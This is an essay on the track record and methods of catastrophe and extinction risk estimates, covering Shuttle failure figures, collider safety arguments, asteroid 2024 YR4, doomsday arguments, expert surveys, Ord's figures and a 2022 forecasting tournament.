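The managers could have checked their figure against the history of rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for early design faults and special care with parts, Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman remarked that it was unclear whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

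Feynman estimated how often the Shuttle's main engines would develop unforeseen problems, which few risk analyses do. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in some 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Most of the causes seemed to have been fixed, but he guessed that at least one new problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for 500 seconds per flight, so this meant one new problem in 500 engine-flights, not counting known faults. Engineers at the manufacturer had put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers had put it at 1 in 100,000.

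Near misses had made the managers more confident. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the solid-fuel rockets, and hot gas had eroded some of them on flights before *Challenger*'s last, in which a seal failed. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under its normal load.

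In 2003 NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. That record was about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under the managers' 1 in 100,000. The comparison is slightly biased towards the engineers, because Feynman collected their figures after the first accident. The 110 flights after *Challenger*, with one loss, are a fairer test, and that record was still more than 300 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

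### Calculations nobody can score

Other calculations concerned events that would have ended the world. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

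In March 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers understood the theory but had left the lithium-7 reaction, which supplied most of the energy, out of their model. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The laboratory's physicists in 1945 had avoided this kind of error and their calculation was right, but nobody could have known that for certain before the test.

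The particle accelerators of the 2000s raised similar fears. Critics worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva might cause one of three disasters. A collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. It might create a "strangelet", a clump of a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the Earth into the same matter. Or it might make a black hole that would swallow the planet.

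The main reply to these fears is the cosmic ray argument. Natural particles have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with much more energy than any accelerator can produce. The comparison isn't exact, because debris from a cosmic ray would shoot away at high speed, while debris from a head-on collision in an accelerator might move slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. Dar, De Rújula and a colleague therefore estimated in 1999 how many strangelets cosmic rays would create by colliding with one another in space. Stars would absorb these strangelets while forming, and dangerous ones would make the stars explode. They used the observed number of exploding stars to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion for each year the RHIC ran.

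Five years after the RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case, which had ignored observer selection. They corrected for it with a model of when planets form. If destruction were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the upper limit on the risk at one in a trillion a year. Thomas's objection to the anthropic shadow suggests that the Earth's survival was useful evidence, so the gap may have been smaller than they thought.

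Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the LHC concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. It is hard to see what could justify such a number. Someone who saw only a one in a billion chance that the physics was wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, would already put the risk at 10^-18, which is 10^22 times higher.

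### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with the argument sound or with it flawed, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) is the chance of X if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The same holds for a flawed argument, which gives

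P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if it were. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed, so reducing the reported figure tenfold would barely change the total.

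Retraction rates offer one check on whether one in a thousand is a fair allowance for flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model built from it or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew of radioactivity. The strangelet argument needed about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far higher than a risk of 2 in a billion.

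The weakest part of this reasoning is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the example above, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total risk to 2 in a billion, only twice the reported figure. Analysts seldom have any evidence about which value to use.

Ord and colleagues used the LHC to illustrate the difficulty. If people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then with a world population of 6.5 billion, the part of the risk due to a flawed argument would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, and wanted further analysis before the LHC started.

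That seems too cautious. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a way to destroy the Earth, and most mistakes don't change the conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the gap in the RHIC argument, their limit on the risk was lower than the original one. For a black hole to swallow the Earth, several separate parts of established physics would have to be wrong, all in ways that increase the danger. The LHC has now run for more than fifteen years without harm, although that can't distinguish a risk of one in a million a year from one in a billion.

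The formula is most useful where somebody has offered a rival estimate, because that estimate supplies the missing number. A NASA manager who gave the engineers even a 10% chance of being right should have put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the official figure. Mueller's and Fouchier's very low estimates fail for the same reason. No such rival estimate exists for strangelets.

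The adjustment matters only when the reported probability is very low, and would hardly change an estimate of 10%. Safety can still be shown, because independent arguments reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and no single mistake could invalidate both, both will fail only one time in a million. Giddings and Mangano built their case this way. They argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any which did not would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. They also argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than Earth's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

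Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove with certainty that doing so won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism either way, they say, not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. They also apply their formula to the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that reports should be taken at face value, the risk in their example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

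### Asteroids

Asteroid impacts are the only hazard in this group for which more observation has clearly reduced the estimated risk. An asteroid a kilometre across, large enough to do damage worldwide, hits the Earth on average roughly once in 500,000 years. Before astronomers had searched the sky, that long-run average was the best available forecast for the next century.

Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its orbit and usually rule out an impact for a hundred years or so. The remaining risk comes mainly from asteroids they haven't found. Surveys have now catalogued more than nine tenths of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, and none of those catalogued is on course to hit within the next century. This knowledge, rather than any change in the asteroids, has reduced the estimated risk from asteroids of that size to less than a tenth of the long-run rate.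 Comets from the outer solar system are a small exception, since they can arrive with little warning.

Smaller asteroids are far more numerous, and astronomers have found a much lower share of them. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. At the end of January 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), it was the first asteroid since Apophis in 2004 to rise above level 2 on the Torino scale, a ten-point scale of impact danger.

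NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and it soon fell to 0.004%. The European Space Agency's separate estimate peaked at 2.8% and had dropped to 0.001% by 25 February.

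ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern. Suppose the asteroid might pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1.3% of it. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.2%, even though the earlier estimate was not a mistake. The next improvement usually leaves the Earth outside the line, and the chance falls to almost nothing.

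If the calculations are well calibrated, about one in 32 asteroids that reach a 3.1% probability of impact should hit, and the probability for the other 31 should fall towards zero, as it did for this one. The 3.1% estimate was therefore not a false alarm in the sense that the 1976 swine flu warning was.

The Moon remained a possible target. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) estimated the chance of a lunar impact at 4.1%, because 410 of about 10,000 simulated orbits that fitted the observations hit the Moon. An impact there would not have threatened people on the ground, but the debris might have damaged satellites.

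Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, because it had become too faint for telescopes on the ground. The James Webb Space Telescope detected it in February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, report that it will miss the Moon's center by about 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. They also rule out any impact on Earth for the next hundred years.

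Their figures show why the chance of a lunar impact changed sharply. Before the new observations, the asteroid's predicted position along the relevant line had a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it was within a stretch of that line about 2,600 kilometres long and some 10,000 kilometres from the best prediction, which gives a chance of about 4%. The new observations reduced the standard deviation to 720 kilometres and put the best prediction about 20,000 kilometres, or 28 standard deviations, from the nearest edge of that stretch.

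The telescope's observations also directly tested the earlier forecast. The asteroid was half a standard deviation from where the 2025 orbit had placed it, so the astronomers had estimated both its path and their own uncertainty well. New surveys should find far more asteroids of this size, which will give astronomers many more chances to check their forecasts. De Wit and colleagues warn that many of these asteroids will fade from view before anyone can rule out an impact.

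## Estimates of human extinction from all causes

Most published estimates of the chance of human extinction from any cause cover periods ending in 2100 or later, so nobody can score them yet. A warning from the late 1960s that the world would soon be unable to feed itself comes closest to a completed test.

### The famine forecast of 1968

In 1968, eight years after his warning about nuclear explosions, C. P. Snow gave a lecture in Missouri on population and food. According to Time (1968), he expected large-scale famine "perhaps in ten years" and a "major catastrophe" before 2000. Rich countries would be "surrounded by a sea of famine" unless three efforts were under way by then: rich countries had to give poor ones perhaps 20% of their national product for 15 years, poor countries had to grow food more efficiently, and everyone had to slow population growth. Snow doubted that people would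 do these things.

The lecture relied on demographers who correctly expected more than 6 billion people by the end of the century; the world passed 6 billion in 1999. The famine forecast was wrong. World food production grew faster than population, and the terrible famines that followed, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, North Korea and elsewhere, were regional. Viewers did watch Ethiopia's famine on television, as Snow had said they would.

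Snow's forecast was wrong even with its exception. The exception required all three efforts, and rich countries' aid never came close to 20% of their national product. But farmers in poor countries did raise their yields, and population growth slowed, so he was wrong about both whether people would act and how much action was necessary.

Many demographers and agronomists agreed with Snow, according to Time, but Addeke Boerma, the head of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, argued that new high-yield cereals would prevent mass famine. He thought rich countries might soon have a problem with oversupply, and by the 1980s the European Community was storing large surpluses of butter and grain. Boerma had much the same facts about population as Snow but paid more attention to how farming was changing.

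### Gott and the doomsday argument

Some of the best-known estimates of extinction use no facts about any hazard. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott started from the age of the human species, about 200,000 years, and assumed that people today live at a random point in its history. There is then a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of that history has already passed. The time remaining is therefore between 1/39 of the time already past and 39 times as long:

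200,000 / 39 ≈ 5,100 years

200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years

Aird (2020) lists these limits in a database of existential risk estimates. They imply a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years, or about 0.0005% a year.

Counting people instead of years raises the estimated risk of extinction in the next century from 0.05% to about 12%. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, and at present rates another 13 billion will be born in the next century. If someone alive today is at a random place in the order of all births, the chance that fewer than 13 billion are still to come is 13/113, or about 12%. In 2016 the physicist Fergus Simpson used a similar argument to put the risk at 0.2% a year, which Beard and colleagues report as a 20% chance of not surviving the century.

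The philosopher John Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter developed the argument as a way of revising an existing belief, and this version is usually called the doomsday argument. Suppose that there are only two possibilities: 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion. An optimist gives the short future a probability of 1%. Someone alive today is roughly the 100-billionth person. If that person could equally well have had any place in the order of births, the chance of having this one is one in 200 billion if the future is short, and one in 200 trillion if it is long. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so

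odds of a short future = 1/99 × 1,000 ≈ 10 to 1

The optimist's 1% has become 91%, without any news about weapons or diseases.

The main objection is that this person might never have existed. A long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so it gives this person 1,000 times as many chances to exist. Anyone who counts their own existence as evidence should therefore multiply the odds of a long future by 1,000, which exactly cancels the first step and returns the probability to 1%. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption. It is awkward because it would also make mere existence strong evidence for any theory in which the universe contains an enormous number of people.

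Nobody has settled which assumption is right, so an argument that gives 91% on one and 1% on the other is a poor basis for a forecast. Gott's simpler reasoning is more useful for events that recur. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, applied it in 2024 to solar storms as large as the one in 1859. A gap of 165 years suggests a 50% chance of another within the next 165 years, or about 4% a decade. A longer reconstructed record gives 6% a decade, but no such record exists for human extinction.

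### Leslie, Bostrom, Rees and Stern

Leslie started from the doomsday argument and adjusted for evidence about particular dangers. In 1996 he put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 percent". That means a risk of extinction of at least 30%, or about 0.07% a year.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it would be wrong to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. Beard and colleagues think this figure came from the same kind of starting point, adjusted for "the balance of evidence". Bostrom gave no deadline, so the figure can't be converted to an annual rate, and no period without such a disaster could refute it.

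Martin Rees was more pessimistic. In a 2003 book, he put the odds that present civilization would survive to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". This is often described as an extinction estimate, even by Beard and colleagues, although civilization could fail without everyone dying. If the annual risk is constant, his forecast implies an 85% chance of surviving to 2026, so civilization's survival so far is little evidence against it.

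The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction to discount future benefits, rather than as a forecast. Economists give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly because there may be nobody alive to enjoy them. At Stern's rate, a benefit a century away keeps about 90% of its weight. According to Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), Stern chose a number that readers would not think too low, since most of them wanted heavier discounting. Aird left it out of the database for this reason.

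The table lists these estimates with three later ones.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Annual rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott, 1993 | Extinction | 5,100 years | 2.5% | 0.0005% | Age of the species |
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | At least 30% | 0.07% | Doomsday argument and judgement |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None given | At least 25% | None | Judgement |
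| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilization | To 2100 | At least 50% | 0.71% | Judgement |
| Stern, 2006 | Extinction | Each year | 0.1% | 0.1% | Assumption for discounting |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 0.23% | Informal survey, median |
| Metaculus users, 2019 | No living humans | To 2100 | 1% | 0.01% | Online forecasts, median |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 0.18% | Judgement |

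Most of these rates could not have held in the past. At 19% a century, humanity would have had about a 1.5% chance of lasting twenty centuries, and it has lasted about 2,000 centuries. Anyone who gives a figure this high is claiming that recent technology has made the present far more dangerous than nearly all of history. That may well be true, but if so, humanity's long survival is little help in checking the totals.

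### The Oxford conference survey

The most frequently repeated estimate of the total risk of human extinction came from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford in July 2008. The organisers asked the researchers there to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median answer of 19% for human extinction.

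The respondents also gave a probability for each of several hazards. If the hazards were independent, the medians would combine to about 16%, leaving three percentage points of the overall estimate for all other causes.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They didn't state how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, although some of the blanks may have meant zero. If a fifth of the participants left a question blank because they thought the disaster was impossible, the published median was higher than what 60% of participants believed. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are also likely to worry about it more than most people do.

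For each hazard, the survey also asked about disasters that would kill at least a million or at least a billion people, and one of these has probably happened. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that a single natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100. COVID-19 passed a million deaths in 2020, so it counts if the virus had a natural origin.

But the 60% estimate was too low even in 2008. Samotsvety counts four natural pandemics of that size in the hundred years to 2024: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. The hundred years before the conference also had four such pandemics, with the 1918 influenza in place of COVID-19. At that rate, the chance of at least one by 2100 was about 98%.

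The same people gave a 25% chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would kill a million people. No such weapons existed in 2008, and none exist now. Their continued absence is weak evidence against the estimate, because a 25% risk spread evenly to 2100 would imply only about a 5% chance of such an attack by now. Still, the respondents seem to have underestimated a familiar danger with a long record while giving a substantial probability to one with no record. That is a reason to doubt their extinction figures, since they could have no record of human extinction to guide them.

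### How the numbers spread

Beard and colleagues rated the methods behind the 67 claims in their review on a four-point scale, from very low to high. The methods included doomsday arguments, extrapolation from past events, fault trees, adapted scientific models, individual judgement, opinion surveys, structured elicitation and prediction markets. They rated doomsday arguments very low for rigour. They rated individual judgement low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty, and opinion surveys slightly higher. Nearly every total in the table above came from one of these three methods.

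Beard and colleagues gave higher marks for rigour to adapted scientific models and to structured elicitation, in which specialists see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Both methods take far more time and money than a guess. They also suspect that people accept one famous person's number more readily than a group's.

All the sources they found on AI relied at least partly on opinion, as did 45% of the sources overall. They also found that researchers kept repeating weak estimates when better ones were available. For example, writers on existential risk widely cite an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt that is higher than most others and that many volcanologists think is too pessimistic.

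Later publications continued to draw on the Oxford survey. Rowe and Beard show that a 2015 report on twelve global risks, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, listed the survey among its sources for AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The survey was the only source for "unknown consequences", to which the report gave 0.1%. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the survey as one of three ways to estimate the risk of extinction from disease, though they acknowledged its weaknesses.

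*Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, an online piece, settled on "~10% or 5-19%" as a number to give people in conversation. It drew on the survey, Stern's discounting assumption, a 2018 magazine article that cited the survey, and a 2016 report that cited both the survey and Stern. Only the survey and Stern supplied original numbers, and Stern's was not a forecast. The piece could not determine where the 5% came from.

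Copying introduced errors too. According to Rowe and Beard, the 2015 report gave synthetic biology a 0.01% chance of ending civilization for good. Aird's database lists the same estimate as 0.0001%, a hundred times lower. Aird acknowledged that such errors were possible and marked which sources he had properly read. He had not properly read the sources for seven of the twelve entries on total risk, including those from Gott, Leslie, Bostrom and Rees.

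Aird also averaged eight of the totals and got 0.22% a year, or about 18% a century. This average would be stronger evidence if the estimates were independent, but Aird warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures and talked at length. Several entries in the database show this. James Fodor wrote his estimates as a direct reply to Ord's. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, described one figure as his opinion before he adjusted for other people's views. Anders Sandberg, who helped run the Oxford survey, produced a nuclear estimate by changing the inputs of a model by David Denkenberger. Denkenberger's model used the false-alarm calculation by Barrett and colleagues and a survey of 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including Denkenberger.

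Critics have used the same numbers. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, rounded the survey's 19% and Ord's 1 in 6 to a single figure of 20% a century, although the first estimate is for extinction and the second is for any existential catastrophe. Thorstad used this figure to argue that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, so getting through this one would save a fairly short future.

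### From nanotechnology to AI

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known recent estimate of the risk from all causes, a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His estimate allows for people taking the danger seriously and acting on it, and he thought the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as before. He asked readers to rely on his numbers only for the order of magnitude.

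Ord's total is close to the survey's, but it is made up of different things.

| Danger | Oxford survey, 2008 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | Part of "other anthropogenic risks", 2% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | About 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Total | 19% | 17% |

The 2008 respondents assigned AI and nanotechnology weapons about a quarter of the total extinction risk each. In Ord's 2020 estimates, AI accounted for well over half of the total, and nanotechnology no longer had its own entry. Ord estimated the risk of a broader outcome than extinction, so his figures should have been somewhat higher than the respondents' if he shared their views, but his figure for nuclear war was ten times lower.

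Some of the change followed events between 2008 and 2020. Computer programs began to beat the best human players at Go and other games, which was a good reason to raise the estimate for AI. Nobody came close to building a machine that could assemble weapons atom by atom, so there was also good reason to lower the estimate for nanotechnology weapons.

The people making the estimates had changed as well. Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* divides the study of existential risk into successive waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope of transforming human beings through technology, and concentrated on the dangers of the technologies that transhumanists expected. The second grew out of longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Nanotechnology was central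 to the first wave's hopes and fears, so its 5% may partly reflect who gave the estimates in 2008.

The total also moved surprisingly little, given how much its largest parts changed. This may be a coincidence, since one figure is the median of a group and the other is one man's opinion. But the same pattern would also appear if people started from a rough sense that the century's total risk is about one in six, then divided that risk among the hazards that worried them most.

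William MacAskill's estimate supports this suspicion. MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, worked closely with Ord in effective altruism, yet he put existential risk in the twenty-first century at about 1%. He had access to the same evidence and arguments, so a difference that large must come mostly from judgement. The median Metaculus user also gave 1%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 8%. Both groups' median estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament were also well below 19%.

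### Evidence or attention?

Estimates by the same person at two dates, with reasons for each change, would help separate the effects of new evidence from those of changing attention. Ord came close to providing this in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He explained which risks had changed since he wrote *The Precipice* and why, but didn't give new numbers.

Clear evidence on two points led Ord to lower his estimate of the risk from climate change. His main concern had been extreme warming. The world turned out to be emitting far less than the worst of the standard scenarios assumed, and climate scientists narrowed their likely range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord saw the lower emissions as a reduction in the danger, because people had cut them below what they would otherwise have been, and the narrower range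 as evidence that the danger had always been smaller than it looked.

He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the loss of a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for reducing nuclear risk. He called the picture for pandemics and AI mixed.

Ord said that none of the figures had "moved that far", and that he had usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. The risk from nuclear war could therefore triple and still round to 1 in 1,000. Such coarse rounding reflects how little anyone knows, but it also makes the published figures largely insensitive to new evidence. Russia's war against Ukraine, a country armed by other nuclear powers, did not change any of them.

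AI is the hardest case. Ord's book focused on AI agents that pursue a goal against human resistance. In the talk, he said this scenario did not directly apply to language models, which are not agents unless people make them into agents. He added that language models learn a great deal about human values from what they read. He worried about the race between large companies but welcomed the new interest from governments. These changes may have cancelled out. But if the main argument for an estimate can change this much without changing the estimate, the estimate probably never depended closely on that argument.

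Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, made a similar complaint about Ord's figures for pandemics. Ord cited the fossil record as strong evidence against a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics, and he noted that Europe recovered from plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in the affected regions. Thorstad found no argument for Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 over any lower figure.

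Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He cited laboratory escapes, wider access to biotechnology, and a Soviet weapons programme that employed 9,000 scientists. Thorstad replied that these facts support a risk of serious outbreaks but fall far short of showing that civilization could end. He quotes a biological weapons expert who concluded that the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A long study for the American government on modifying dangerous viruses considered no outcome worse than 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity.

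Thorstad is right that nothing in this evidence supports 1 in 30 over 1 in 300, but that doesn't show that the risk is very low. Thorstad suggests that the risk from most kinds of event is one in ten billion or less and that anyone who claims more must justify it. However, a reader who gives Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 even a 1% chance of being right should put the risk from engineered pandemics at 0.03% a century or higher. That is close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of about 0.02% a century for biological war and terrorism. They extrapolated from past attacks and wars, but their most important step was a guess that one in ten disasters with more than five billion deaths would end in extinction.

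Readers raised two objections under Thorstad's post. Thorstad had argued that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce a single existential catastrophe. One reader answered that the proper comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill most of the people they infected. Thorstad also thought amateur biology posed little danger, because studies had found no evidence for the alarming claims about it. The second objection was that Ord's estimate covers a century, and amateurs in 2085 may have far more dangerous tools than today's, which nobody could have evidence about yet.

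This second point is a good reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of safety, but it doesn't help in choosing a number, because the unknown tools of 2085 are as compatible with a risk of 1 in 3,000 as with 1 in 30. Snow had the same problem in 1968. He knew how fast the population was growing, but his forecast depended on what farmers would be able to do thirty years later.

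## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Specialists and superforecasters argued about their probabilities for months and could then revise them, a more thorough process than the guesses and quick surveys behind most earlier estimates of total risk. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) treated the results as the "gold standard" for estimating future risks of biological catastrophe, though he warned that they were not necessarily correct.

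### How the tournament worked

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that he and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant in 2021, after Ord's *The Precipice* was published and COVID-19 began. They could not find a systematic survey of what specialists in different fields thought about all these risks together.

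Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the institute, counts 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, though some accounts swap the last two numbers. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 on nuclear risk, 12 on biological risk, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general.

The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which may have raised the specialists' estimates. Karger suspects that some of the most worried specialists were too busy to join. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

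Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the final stage each team read the forecasts of other teams. Everyone had to estimate the main risks of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answer a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

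### Paying for forecasts of 2100

The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would close in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. They also gave cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful. An accuracy prize could not work for questions about 2100, because hardly anyone would make an effort for a small payment due 78 years later.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions with deadlines after 2030, as the 2024 nuclear survey later did. Participants earned nothing for their own estimates but could earn rewards by predicting what the superforecasters and the specialists would say.

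*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains why this might reward honest effort. Suppose two teams of good forecasters must each predict the other's median answer without communicating. If each expects the other to study the question and give its best guess, the surest way to match that guess is to study the question too. Neither team can then do better by changing its approach. But if everyone expected everyone else to write 50%, writing 50% would also score well, so the organisers have to make collusion and lazy guessing difficult.

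Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with known answers. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group was rewarded for accuracy, another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and the third received neither reward. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the method can't correct a mistake that the whole target group makes. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as one did. Anyone rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' estimate would have earned a top score by repeating their mistake.

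In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median among the five people who made up the best fifth at reciprocal scoring was 0.24%.

Some of this pattern may be an artefact. If people assume that others think much as they do, someone who believes 30% will miss a median of 3% by far more percentage points than someone who believes 0.01%. Superforecasters did better than specialists only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

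### Where the groups disagreed

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The specialists' figures for AI and nuclear war come from experts in those fields. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
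| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, though in relative terms they differed almost as much on extinction from nuclear war. Clancy's estimates of whether faster science is worth its dangers depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

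The two groups agreed about the risk from natural causes, which forecasters can estimate from past cases. Karger takes this as a sign that the specialists were not just more alarmed about everything or worse at handling small numbers. Their estimates were higher than the other group's for events with no precedent, where forecasters had to rely on arguments.

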